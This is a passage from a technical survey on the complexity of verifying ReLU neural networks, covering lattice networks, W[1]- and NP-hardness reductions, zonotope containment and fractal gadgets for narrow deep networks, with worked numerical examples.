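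The network's depth no longer matters, but the number of hyperplanes is quadratic in p, which doubles the exponent. For one output and one output constraint, Ferlez and Shoukry bound the running time by a constant times d · q · p^(2d+3)/d!, multiplied by the time for one LP. This is polynomial in the size of the lattice network for every fixed d.

The experiments tested the algorithm on 20 random lattice networks of each of eight sizes, using 24 processor cores. The networks had two inputs, one output, and between 8 and 64 affine functions, with as many groups as functions. The time to list the regions grew almost in proportion to their number. With 64 functions, there are 2,016 lines where two functions are equal, and these form at most 2,033,137 regions. The actual counts were slightly lower because any point where ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ and ℓ₂ = ℓ₃ also has ℓ₁ = ℓ₃, so three lines meet there.

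Two further tests measured verification itself. In one, the program checked a random output constraint, and the times varied widely because it stopped at the first violation. In the other, the network controlled a simulated system, and the program checked whether the system would stay within a given set of states. Every network failed, and the program usually found the violation early in its search, so the short running times reflect how fast it finds violations, not how fast it proves that there are none.

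The experiments support polynomial growth in the number of functions, but they used only two inputs, so they could not test how much more computation additional inputs would require. With ten inputs, the same 2,016 hyperplanes could produce about 3 · 10^26 regions.

### Upper and lower limits on the output

Some properties of lattice networks are much easier to verify than others. In *Fast BATLLNN*, Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021) consider constraints that keep each output between two fixed limits, and they treat the two limits separately.

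The maximum exceeds an upper limit b exactly when some group's minimum does, which means that all functions in that group exceed b at the same input. Each group gives a system of linear inequalities, so checking the limit takes about one LP per group, plus some extra work for the strict inequality. In the example, f reaches 3/4 if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3/4 and 1 − 2x₂ ≥ 3/4, and (1, 0) satisfies both. This check does not require listing the regions, and d does not appear in the exponent.

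Checking whether f falls below a lower limit a is more complicated, because every group must then contain some function below a. There can be exponentially many ways to choose one function from each group, such as 2^q for q groups of two. Ferlez and colleagues instead list the regions formed by the p hyperplanes ℓᵢ = a. The same functions are below a throughout each region, and f is below a there if every group contains at least one of them. Their proposition states this condition correctly, but the algorithm as they describe it checks whether every function below a belongs to some group, which is not enough. Using p hyperplanes instead of about p²/2 lowers the leading exponent from 2d to d.

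Verifying the lower limit is hard when the number of inputs can grow. Ferlez and Shoukry argued that lattice networks inherit the hardness of 3-SAT because they can represent the networks used in the reduction. They did not account for the size of the lattice form. For example, the single-output network for v variables contains a sum of v distances |xᵢ − 1/2|, and this sum alone has 2^v different affine pieces.

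Their conclusion is still correct, because a formula can be written as a small lattice network directly. For the 3-SAT formula used earlier, (X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₁) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃), take

f(x) = max{min(1 − x₀, 1 − x₁), min(x₀, 1 − x₁, x₂), min(x₁, 1 − x₂, 1 − x₃)}.

A satisfying assignment, written as zeros and ones, makes every minimum 0. Conversely, if f(x) < 1/2, each clause has a literal whose value is above 1/2, so setting Xᵢ to true exactly when xᵢ > 1/2 satisfies the formula. The construction needs at most 2v affine functions and one group per clause. Deciding whether a lattice network can fall below a given limit is therefore NP-hard, while deciding whether it can exceed a given limit takes polynomial time for any number of inputs.

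Ferlez and colleagues report that their tool verified lattice networks 400 to 1,900 times faster than leading general verifiers. Exploiting the lattice structure is therefore valuable when a network has it. They did not study converting ordinary networks to lattice form, so their results do not show that conversion would be worthwhile.

### What converting a deep network can cost

Ferlez and Shoukry conclude that verification is "not per se a 'hard' problem" as a function of network size. This holds for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, and the algorithm of Froese and colleagues extends it to any fixed number of hidden layers. It also holds for lattice networks if "size" means the size of the lattice form.

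Ferlez and Shoukry acknowledge that converting a deep network to lattice form can make it exponentially larger. A lattice network must store every affine function that appears in its output, and they cite a family of deep networks in which the number of these functions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the lattice form could therefore take exponential time in the size of the original network.

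A network with one input is enough to show the effect. On inputs between 0 and 1, the function

T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T to its own output gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles their number. After h applications, the network has h hidden layers and 2h neurons, but its graph consists of 2^h line segments, each belonging to a different affine function. For h = 20, the original network has 40 neurons, and its lattice form must store 1,048,576 affine functions.

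Some conversions need fewer resources than this. Ferlez and Shoukry note that a lattice network stores each affine function only once, however many separate regions use it. Engineers can also avoid conversion by training a lattice network from the start. *AReN*, which was designed for this purpose, calculates before training how large a lattice network must be to reproduce the optimal controller exactly, for a common type of controller.

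## Why the input dimension stays in the exponent

Listing the linear regions of a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of w neurons takes about w^d · poly(N) time. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, there can be about 2.7 · 10^23 regions. A fixed-parameter algorithm would take f(d) · poly(N) time instead. It might still be slow with ten inputs, but its running time would grow with the number of neurons at the same polynomial rate as with two inputs.

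An earlier result gave some reason to hope for such an algorithm. Deciding whether a ReLU layer ever maps two inputs to the same output also seemed to require about m^d steps, until Froese and colleagues (2024) reduced this to (d + 1)^d. They left open whether a similar improvement is possible for verification, and the question was posed again as an open problem at COLT 2025, a conference on learning theory. Froese and colleagues (2026) then showed that no such algorithm exists unless FPT = W[1].

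The proof concerns a simple problem called positivity, which is to decide whether a network f with d inputs and one output has f(x) > 0 for some x in ℝ^d. A verifier solves this problem by checking whether f(x) ≤ 0 everywhere, so any lower bound for positivity also applies to verification in general.

### From coloured graphs to networks

The reduction starts from Multicolored Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k pairwise adjacent vertices, one of each colour. Like Clique, this problem is W[1]-hard in k, and under the ETH no algorithm solves it in ρ(k) · n^o(k) time on graphs with n vertices, for any computable function ρ.

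The network has one input per colour. Every vertex gets a positive whole number as its label, and setting the input x_c to a label selects the vertex with that label. A node spike rewards such a selection. For a vertex with label a, it is

ReLU(8(x − a + 1/8)) − ReLU(16(x − a)) + ReLU(8(x − a − 1/8)).

The spike is 0 up to a − 1/8. The first neuron then makes it rise to 1 at a, the second turns it downwards, and the third flattens it at 0 from a + 1/8 onwards.

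Edges get spikes too. If an edge joins vertices with labels a and b, the network computes s = x₁ + x₂ − a − b from the inputs for their two colours, and then

ReLU(4(s + 1/4)) − ReLU(8s) + ReLU(4(s − 1/4)).

This is 1 when the two inputs add up to a + b, and 0 when their sum differs from a + b by at least 1/4.

An edge spike depends only on the sum of two inputs, so the sum has to identify the edge. With ordinary numbering, different pairs can have the same sum. If the first colour has labels 1 and 2 and the second has labels 3 and 4, then 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, and a spike for the edge 1–4 would also appear at the pair 2 and 3. Froese and colleagues therefore take the labels from a Sidon set, a set of positive integers whose pairwise sums all differ. They build it greedily by always adding the smallest number that repeats no sum, which gives a sequence starting 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21. The n-th label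 only has to avoid numbers of the form a + b − c, where a, b and c are earlier labels. There are at most (n − 1)³ of these, so the n-th label is at most (n − 1)³ + 1. Powers of two also have distinct pairwise sums, but they grow exponentially.

In a small instance with two colours, the first colour has labels 1 and 2, the second has labels 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. The network has two inputs, and its output is the total of four node spikes and one edge spike, which is at the sum 9. Each spike takes three neurons, so the network has 15 neurons.

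| Input (x₁, x₂) | Node spikes on x₁ | Node spikes on x₂ | Edge spike | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 8) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (17/16, 8) | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 9/4 |
| (3/2, 15/2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The input (1, 4) selects two vertices without an edge between them, and the output is only 2. The last input has the right sum but selects no vertex.

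The network sums one function for each of the k colours and one for each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of colours. Each function takes values between 0 and 1, so the output is at most T = k + k(k − 1)/2. If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, the input made of those vertices' labels makes every function equal 1, so the output is T.

For the converse, suppose the output exceeds T − 1 at some input. Then none of the T functions is zero there, so each x_c is less than 1/8 away from exactly one label, and the sum of any two inputs is less than 1/4 away from the sum of their labels. The edge spikes for these two colours are centred at different whole numbers and extend only 1/4 to each side, so only a spike for an edge between the two selected vertices can be positive. Since one of the spikes is positive, that edge exists. This holds for every pair, so the selected vertices form a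 clique.

The largest output is therefore T if the graph has such a clique and at most T − 1 if it doesn't. This also holds when fractional inputs are allowed, because any input with an output above T − 1 can be rounded to labels. Subtracting T − 1 in the output bias gives g = f − (T − 1), whose maximum is 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise, so the question becomes whether g is ever positive. In the example, g = f − 2.

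### Five inputs and a million neurons

For a graph with 1,000 vertices, 200 in each of five colours, the network has only five inputs but up to 1.2 million neurons, three for every vertex and every edge. Earlier reductions used one input per variable of a formula or one per vertex of a graph, so a graph with 1,000 vertices gave 1,000 inputs. A verifier that runs in 2^d · poly(N) time would need at least 2^1000 steps on such a network, so those reductions don't rule it out. On the new network, the same verifier would take 2^5 · poly(N) time. In general, it would find cliques of size k in 2^k · poly(N) time, which would put Multicolored Clique in FPT. Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard in d, even with a single hidden layer.

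This argument works because a single real-valued input can distinguish any number of vertices, whereas a 3-SAT reduction uses each input to encode only one bit.

W[1]-hardness would follow from any reduction in which d depends only on k, but the running-time bound also requires d to grow linearly with k. Since N is polynomial in n, an algorithm for positivity with running time ρ(d) · N^o(d) would then solve Multicolored Clique in ρ(k) · n^o(k) time and contradict the ETH. To keep d linear in k, the reduction reads each edge from the sum of two existing inputs. If it used a separate input for each pair of colours, d would be about k²/2, and the same argument would rule out only running times of the form ρ(d) · N^o(√d).

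Region listing is thus optimal for one hidden layer up to a constant factor in the exponent. Froese and colleagues ask whether w^(cd) is possible for some c < 1, and their reduction does not rule this out. The constructed network can have about n² neurons, so an algorithm taking w^(d/2) steps would need about n^k steps on it, which is no faster than trying every choice of k vertices. The constant matters in practice. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, halving the exponent reduces 10^30 steps to 10^15.

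### Removing the biases

The problem remains hard even if every bias is zero. A standard construction adds an input y and multiplies every bias by it, so the new network matches the original at y = 1. Multiplying the input of a network without biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so a positive output at any y > 0 implies one at y = 1. However, negative values of y could produce new positive outputs unrelated to the graph.

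Froese and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the hidden biases by y and the output bias by |y|, which takes two more neurons. The new function h must satisfy h(x, 1) = h(−x, −1), so that negative values of y only repeat what happens at positive ones. The supplement to their conference paper shows that this holds exactly when the sums received by the hidden neurons, multiplied by their output weights, add up to zero. For a node spike with t = x − a, the total is (8t + 1) − 16t + (8t − 1) = 0. An edge spike cancels in the same way, and all spikes vanish at y = 0.

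The hardness result for networks without biases also carries over to small input sets. In 2024, Froese and colleagues moved such networks into an arbitrary ball by adjusting the biases, which leaves the input dimension d unchanged. Verifying a bound on the output is therefore hard in d even if the allowed inputs form a tiny ball around one point, as in a robustness question.

### Sparse connections and small weights

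In the network with biases, every hidden neuron depends on at most two inputs. Each node spike depends on only one input, while each edge spike depends on two and so makes them interact. Two is the smallest number of inputs per neuron for which the problem can be hard, at least if the constraints bound each input separately.

The network's weights and biases are also small, with none exceeding 16n³ when the labels are at most n³. Froese and colleagues (2026) conclude that assuming sparse and small weights does not help, even with one hidden layer. They add that it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions low, or whether trained networks satisfy them.

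"Small" here means polynomial in the size of the graph. This matters because verification becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the weights and biases of the single hidden layer all come from a fixed finite list, such as −1, 0 and 1. With that list and d inputs, only 3^(d+1) different neurons are possible. Merging identical neurons by adding their output weights therefore leaves at most 729 neurons for five inputs, however large the original layer was. Verification by listing the regions of the merged network then takes f(d) · poly(N) time. With 8-bit weights the bound rises to 256^(d+1) neurons, so the argument is useful only for very coarse weights and few inputs.

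### Zonotope containment

Positivity for one hidden layer without biases can be restated in terms of zonotope containment, the geometric problem of deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another. The zonotope of the vectors w₁, …, wₘ is the set of all sums formed by taking one point from each segment between 0 and wᵢ. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the unit square. Zonotope containment also arises in robotics and control, where zonotopes can describe the states a system may reach.

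The connection starts from a single neuron. ReLU(w · x) is the largest value of y · x for any point y on the segment from 0 to w, because the maximum lies at one of the two ends. Adding neurons adds segments, so a sum of ReLUs measures how far a zonotope extends in direction x. Any output weight can be scaled to 1 or −1 by absorbing its size into the neuron. The network is then the difference of two such measurements,

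f(x) = (extent of Z⁺ in direction x) − (extent of Z⁻ in direction x),

where Z⁺ comes from the neurons with output weight 1 and Z⁻ from the others. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, it extends no further in any direction, so f is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates it from Z⁻, and f is positive in the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane.

If Z⁻ is the unit square and Z⁺ is the segment from 0 to (1, 1), then Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is never positive. If Z⁺ is instead the segment from 0 to (1, −1), it extends below the square, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) equals 1 at (0, −1).

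Checking the small graph above for the required edge becomes a zonotope containment problem in three dimensions. After its biases are removed, the network has 17 neurons, ten with positive output weights and seven with negative ones. The graph contains the edge exactly when the zonotope with ten segments does not fit inside the one with seven.

The hardness proof by Kulmburg and Althoff left open whether containment is easier in low dimensions. It is, but only to a limited degree. Listing the corners of the inner zonotope and testing each with an LP takes n^(d−1) · poly(N) time for n segments in dimension d. Non-containment is W[1]-hard by reduction from positivity, and under the ETH every algorithm's running time has an exponent at least proportional to d.

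### Approximating the maximum

Verifiers often compute bounds on the output instead of its exact maximum, but approximating the maximum over a polyhedron within any factor is also W[1]-hard in d, and the ETH rules out a running time of ρ(d) · N^o(d). On the box where every input lies between 0 and n³, the function g has a maximum of 1 if the graph has the clique and at most 0 if it does not. An algorithm that approximates the maximum within a factor of 1,000 must return at least 1/1,000 in the first case and at most 0 in the second, so it solves Multicolored Clique. The same argument holds for every other factor.

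The result depends partly on the choice of zero as the threshold. Before the subtraction, the maximum is either T or at most T − 1, and an estimate within a factor of two is too coarse to distinguish, for example, 10 from 9. Both versions have the gap of 1, however, so estimating the maximum with an additive error below 1/2 is as hard as computing it exactly in either one.

Computing the Lipschitz constant, the network's steepest slope, is also W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer. The proof adds an input y, and changing y shifts every other input by T times as much. When the inputs are just below the labels of a clique, all spikes rise together and the slope in y is 8T². Without a clique, no input makes all T functions positive at once. In every region at least one of them adds nothing to the slope, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 8T² − 8. For the small graph, where T = 3, the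 slope of 72 compares with a bound of 64. With two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is W[1]-hard.

The Lipschitz constant is easier to approximate when a network with one hidden layer has only positive output weights, which makes it convex. Z⁻ is then empty, and the constant is the length of the longest vector in a single zonotope. A known randomised method replaces this zonotope with one that has only about d · log d/ε² segments and differs from it by a factor of at most 1 + ε. Listing the corners of the smaller zonotope gives an estimate in fixed-parameter time. The method doesn't work for positivity, because a small relative error in each of two zonotopes can be larger than the difference between them. Three groups proved independently in 2026 that computing the constant exactly is still hard for most ways of measuring length, including Euclidean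 length.

### Deeper networks and deeper formulas

Each additional hidden layer raises the level of hardness. For every fixed h, positivity is W[h]-hard in d for networks with h hidden layers. For h ≥ 2, the proof uses logic formulas instead of graphs and is simpler, because a network with more than one hidden layer can first decode its inputs and then evaluate a formula on the result.

The formulas alternate between "and" and "or" on h levels, starting with "and" on the outside, and the question is whether setting exactly k variables to true can satisfy them. This problem is W[h]-hard in k. The network has k inputs, and each names one variable to set to true. Take h = 2, k = 2 and the formula

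(z₁ ∨ z₂) ∧ (z₂ ∨ z₃) ∧ (z₃ ∨ z₄).

The first hidden layer places a spike at each of the numbers 1 to 4 on both inputs, which takes 24 neurons. For each clause, let S be the sum of the spikes that belong to its variables. The second hidden layer computes the clause's value, ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 1), which caps S at 1. The output layer adds the three clause values and subtracts 2, so the output is positive only if all three values are positive.

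At (2, 3), all three clauses have the value 1 and the output is 1. At (1, 2), the clause totals are 2, 1 and 0, which the cap reduces to 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0. Without the cap, the extra 1 from the first clause would offset the 0 from the third.

A deeper formula needs one more hidden layer for each extra level. An "and" of p values between 0 and 1 with total S becomes ReLU(S − p + 1) − ReLU(S − p), which is positive only if all p values are positive. The first hidden layer decodes the input, the remaining h − 1 hidden layers evaluate the inner levels, and the output layer evaluates the outermost "and". The weft in the definition of W[h] is the number of these levels of large "and" and "or" gates.

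If h is even, the hard formulas contain no negations. Two inputs may then name the same variable, because setting more variables to true cannot make the formula false. If h is odd, all variables in the hard formulas are negated, so naming fewer than k different variables could satisfy a formula that no choice of k different variables satisfies. The network therefore also gives a higher output when the inputs are whole numbers between 1 and the number of variables, and when they differ from each other, which it measures with min(1, |x₁ − x₂|) for each pair.

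This approach does not work with one hidden layer, because the layer that decodes the inputs feeds directly into the output, which can only add up that layer's values. The clique reduction avoids this problem by testing two selections at once inside an edge spike.

The higher levels add little to the lower bounds on running time. For every fixed h, the ETH rules out a running time of ρ(d) · N^o(d), the same bound as for one hidden layer, because a shallow network can be extended with layers that just pass their values on. The higher levels do give a different kind of evidence for hardness. Even if someone found a fixed-parameter algorithm for one hidden layer, and so disproved FPT ≠ W[1], there might still be none for two hidden layers.

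### Two questions that are easier for one layer

A small input dimension does help with some other questions about networks. One is whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. The (d + 1)^d algorithm for deciding this works because of a limit that verification lacks. A layer fails to be injective exactly when, in some region, the weight vectors of the active neurons do not span the input space. The input can then move in some direction without changing the sum at any active neuron. For instance, if the neurons are ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), only the first is active at (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.1), and both points give the outputs 0.5, 0 and 0.

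The algorithm can stop after d steps because every neuron it makes active has a weight vector linearly independent of the earlier ones, and d such vectors span the input space. In verification, the output can depend on every active neuron, so the limit of d steps does not apply.

The 2026 paper describes this algorithm as a result about networks with one hidden layer. The 2024 proof by Froese and colleagues covers the layer on its own, without output weights that mix its neurons, and lists networks with an output layer among the open questions. With two hidden layers the advantage is gone. Given a network f with one hidden layer, consider the map that keeps x and replaces a further input t with

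t − 2 · ReLU(t) + 2 · ReLU(t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, this increases with t for all t. If f(x) > 0, it decreases as t goes from 0 to f(x), and it has the same value at t = −f(x) and t = f(x). The map is therefore not injective exactly when f(x) > 0 for some x. This makes deciding non-injectivity W[1]-hard in d for two hidden layers and W[h − 1]-hard in d for h hidden layers.

The complexity of testing whether a network outputs zero everywhere changes even more abruptly. With one hidden layer, the test takes polynomial time for any number of inputs. The network's slope changes only at the neurons' hyperplanes, and by the same amount everywhere along each hyperplane. The test therefore groups the neurons that share a hyperplane and adds up their contributions. If any total is nonzero, the network bends at that hyperplane, so it is not zero everywhere. If all totals are zero, the network is a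 single affine function, which is easy to check. The same test decides whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, since their difference also has one hidden layer.

With a second hidden layer, the network can compute ReLU(g(x)), which is nonzero somewhere exactly when g can be positive. For the small graph, this function is ReLU(f − 2), which is zero except within 1/8 of the point (1, 8) in each coordinate, where it rises to 1. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers is nonzero somewhere is W[1]-hard in d, and so is deciding whether two such networks compute different functions. Checking convexity also becomes hard with two hidden layers, but takes polynomial time with one, where every total must bend upwards.

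### The exact level in the hierarchy

Positivity for one hidden layer is W[1]-hard, and Froese and colleagues (2026) show that it belongs to W[P]. The gap between these bounds is wide, because W[P] contains every W[t] and is defined by the same circuit problem without a limit on weft or depth. Membership in W[P] requires a certificate of at most ρ(d) · log N bits. An activation pattern has m bits, which is too many. Instead, after adding a large box to bound every region, one can describe a region by d + 1 of its corners, each given as the intersection of d hyperplanes. Naming one hyperplane takes about log m bits, so the certificate has about d² · log m bits.

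Nobody knows whether the problem lies in W[t] for any t, or whether it is W[2]-hard. Membership in some W[t] is also open for two hidden layers. The W[P] certificate seems to extend to any fixed depth by describing one region per hidden layer. Froese and colleagues do this for networks with a single input, but they state the general result only for one hidden layer.

The central question is whether positivity with h hidden layers is complete for W[h]. Depth in networks would then correspond exactly to weft in circuits. If the problem is complete for W[h] and the levels of the hierarchy differ, no fixed-parameter algorithm can convert every network with h hidden layers into an equivalent one with h − 1. One obstacle to a proof is that a ReLU neuron adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, which circuits of "and" and "or" gates with bounded weft may be unable to do. Froese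 and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the more modest goal of placing the problem in a similar hierarchy built from threshold gates.

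## Hardness with a single input: the part played by depth and width

With one input, listing the linear regions of a network takes about w^h · poly(N) time, so the exponent grows with the depth. A faster algorithm for deep networks would have to avoid listing every region, which is easy for some deep networks.

### Folding an interval

The tent map T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2), the earlier example of a network with a very large lattice form, stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it in the middle, so x and 1 − x map to the same value. T maps each half of the interval onto the full range from 0 to 1, so a second application folds each half again. Each application doubles the number of linear pieces, so h applications produce 2^h pieces, each with slope 2^h or −2^h. This network has 2h neurons, which could produce at most 2h + 1 pieces in a single hidden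 layer.

Despite its many pieces, this network is easy to verify. Each copy of T passes a single number to the next. If the possible values of that number fill an interval, T maps them onto another interval. For example, if the allowed inputs are between 0.3 and 0.4, the possible values range from 0.6 to 0.8 after one copy, 0.4 to 0.8 after two, 0.4 to 1 after three, and 0 to 1 after four. Finding each interval requires only the two ends of the previous one and a check of whether it contains 1/2, so twenty such steps are enough to verify a network with about a million linear pieces.

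The number of regions therefore limits verification by listing them, but a network with many regions can still be easy to verify. Folding discards information. For example, it maps both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6, so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs. The networks in the hardness proofs also fold the input, but they pass on a record of which side of the fold it was on.

### Digits as choices

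Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether f(x) > 0 for some x is NP-hard even for networks with one input, as long as the number of hidden layers is unrestricted. They start from the same problem that gave W[h]-hardness in d, which is to decide whether an "and/or" formula can be satisfied by setting exactly k of its n variables to true. The earlier network used k inputs to specify the k variables, whereas the new one encodes them as the base-n digits of a single input.

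With ten variables z₀, …, z₉ and k = 2, the input x = 37 names z₃ and z₇. To extract the first digit, the network computes a step at each of the nine thresholds 10, 20, …, 90. The step at threshold s is

ReLU(2(x − s + 1/2)) − ReLU(2(x − s)),

which is 0 up to s − 1/2, rises to 1 at s, and stays at 1 from there on. For x = 37, the steps at 10, 20 and 30 equal 1 and the other six equal 0. Their sum is 3, the first digit. Subtracting 10 · 3 from x leaves 7 for the next hidden layer, which does the same with the thresholds 1, 2, …, 9 and obtains the second digit, 7.

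The nine steps take 18 neurons. The first layer needs one more neuron to carry x, because the subtraction comes after the steps, and the second layer needs one more to carry the digit 3. Three digits would need an additional layer at the start, with thresholds at 100, 200, …, 900. In general, k digits need k layers, and a single number can represent any of the n^k lists of k names. The thresholds can be almost as large as n^k, but writing one down takes only about k · log₂ n bits, so the construction takes polynomial time even when k grows with n.

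The decoded digits then go into the network for the formula. This network adds one hidden layer for each level of "and" and "or". For the formula (z₁ ∨ z₃) ∧ (z₆ ∨ z₇), the complete network has four hidden layers. Its output is positive at 37 but not at 31, because 31 makes both z₆ and z₇ false.

Inputs that are not whole numbers can produce meaningless digits. At x = 39.75, the step at 40 is halfway up, so the first layer's sum is 3.5. The remainder is 39.75 − 35 = 4.75, from which the second layer obtains 4.5. The reduction from 3-SAT needed a special gadget to handle fractional inputs. Here the decoder only has to be correct at whole numbers, because if no choice of k variables satisfies the formula, the formula network's output is never positive, whatever real numbers it receives.

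With unrestricted depth, verification is para-NP-hard in the number of inputs, so it is not in XP unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues prove the same hardness with a single input (d = 1) for deciding whether a network is nonzero anywhere, and for approximating its maximum or its Lipschitz constant within any factor.

The result depends on exact arithmetic. If a computer stores the single input in 32 bits, the input has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and one could run the network on all of them. The problem is hard only if the number of digits in the input can keep growing. For example, naming ten out of 1,000 variables takes a 30-digit number, or about 100 bits.

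### Trading inputs for layers

The k choices can be split among d inputs so that each carries at most ⌈k/d⌉ digits (k/d rounded up). The network decodes all inputs in parallel, so a formula with t levels takes ⌈k/d⌉ + t hidden layers. The table shows the trade-off for 12 choices and two levels.

| Inputs d | Digits per input | Decoding layers | Hidden layers h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
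| 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, each input already represents a single variable, so the decoding layer isn't needed. Leaving it out gives back the network with k inputs.

For a fixed number of inputs, h grows in proportion to k, so a lower bound for the formula problem becomes a lower bound in terms of depth. Under the ETH, no algorithm runs in ρ(h) · N^o(h) time for any computable function ρ, so for fixed d, region listing is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. Verification is also W[t]-hard for every t when h is the parameter, even with one input.

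Froese and colleagues also rule out an algorithm whose exponent is about h + d instead of h · d, a possibility that the lower bounds for fixed h and for fixed d leave open. For a network with ten inputs and ten hidden layers, that exponent would be 20 rather than 100. They divide the choices evenly, so that d is about √k and h is too, apart from the few layers for the formula. An algorithm with exponent h + d would then solve the formula problem with an exponent of roughly 2√k, but under the ETH the exponent must be at least proportional to k. More generally, no algorithm runs in ρ(h, d) · N^o((h+d)²) time, so the effects of depth and input dimension on the exponent multiply when the two grow together.

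### Surjectivity: easy with one input, hard with two

Surjectivity is one property of deep networks that does become easy to check with a single input. A network with one output is surjective if it can output every real number. Froese and colleagues use their 2024 result that setting all biases to zero does not change whether a network is surjective. Roughly, this is because the biases hardly matter for very large inputs.

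Without biases, the output is proportional to the input on each side of zero, so the outputs at 1 and −1 determine all others. The network is surjective exactly when one of these two outputs is positive and the other negative, so two evaluations are enough to determine whether it is surjective, at any depth. For example, removing the biases from f(x) = ReLU(x − 5) − 3 · ReLU(2 − x) gives ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(−x), which equals 1 at x = 1 and −3 at x = −1, so f is surjective.

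Surjectivity is NP-hard even with two inputs, which allow infinitely many directions away from the origin instead of the two that one input allows. The proof takes the hard network with one input x and removes its biases by adding a second input y, as in the earlier proof for positivity. The resulting network is negative at (0, 1), so it is surjective exactly when it is also positive somewhere, which happens exactly when the original network is positive somewhere.

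### Four neurons per layer

The layers of the digit decoder are wide, since each needs about two neurons for every variable of the formula. This leaves open whether deep networks with few inputs are easier to verify if each layer is also narrow.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, preprint dated 6 October 2026) shows that deciding whether a network with one input outputs exactly 0 for some x is NP-complete even with only four neurons per layer. In one version of the problem, x can be any number between 0 and 1, while in the other it must be one of finitely many code points, each of which represents an assignment of truth values.

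| Width | Any x between 0 and 1 | Code points only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | open | NP-complete |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

They conjecture that the problem is NP-hard at width 2.

The problem is easy at width 1 because the network's output either never decreases or never increases as the input grows. Each hidden layer replaces a number z with ReLU(az + b), which has this property, and composing such functions preserves it. The network's graph has at most 2h + 2 linear pieces, and the inputs with output 0 form a single interval, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time.

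The NP-hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. A code point represents an assignment by its digits in base 4, with 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". The assignment (true, false, true) becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

Skipping the digit 2 leaves a gap that the network needs. ReLU networks are continuous, so their output cannot jump from one digit to another. In ordinary binary, the first digit changes from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2, and there are codes arbitrarily close to 1/2 on both sides. One could limit the length of the codes and fit a steep ramp between the nearest two, but it would have to become steeper with every additional digit. In base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, codes that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and codes that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The function

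lead(x) = 3 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(8x − 4))

equals 1 up to 1/2, rises to 3 across the gap, and stays at 3 from 3/4 on. It gives the correct first digit for codes of any length. Because one ReLU is nested inside the other, each of the two layers needs only one neuron for this calculation and one to carry x.

Replacing x with 4x − lead(x) removes the first digit. Starting from 29/64, this gives 13/16, then 1/4, then 0, and the digits removed are 1, 3 and 1.

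To check the clauses, the network carries a second number p, which starts at 0. For each clause, it replaces p with 3/4 + p/4 and goes through the digits of x. When a digit makes part of the clause true, the network subtracts 3/4 from p, but only if p is at least 3/4, so it subtracts at most once per clause. It also moves each digit from the front of x to the end after reading it, so x goes from 29/64 to 53/64, to 23/64, and back to 29/64, ready for the next clause.

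For the clauses (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) and (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃), the assignment (true, false, true) makes the first clause false, so p stays at 3/4. The second clause initially changes p to 3/4 + 3/16 = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4. Because this clause is true, the first digit then changes from 3 to 0, which lowers p to 3/16, or 0.03 in base 4. The 0 represents the true second clause and the 3 represents the false first clause. In general, p ends at 0 exactly when every clause is true.

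The network stores only x and p and uses one more neuron for calculations, so it has width 3. It encodes all variables in a single number and checks the clauses one after another, so its depth is proportional to the number of variables times the number of clauses. The reductions described earlier had one input per variable and checked all clauses at once.

At width 3, part of the difficulty comes from the input constraint. The code points are isolated, so a conjunction of linear inequalities cannot describe them, and the result does not apply to verification over an interval.

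### The fractal gadget

The clause checks have no meaning between the code points. At x = 5/8, for example, the extracted digit is 2, which stands for neither truth value. A ReLU network cannot fix this by moving every input to a code point, because it computes a continuous function and would have to send all inputs to the same code point. Bournez and colleagues instead add to the output a penalty that is zero at the code points and large at most other inputs.

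The penalty comes from applying a function F repeatedly. If the first base-4 digit of x is 1 or 3, F removes it. Otherwise F(x) = 1, and since F(1) = 1, the value stays at 1. For three variables, the network applies F three times.

| Input x | In base 4 | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29/64 | 0.131 | 13/16 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 59/128 | 0.1312 | 27/32 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 0.12 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
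| 5/8 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

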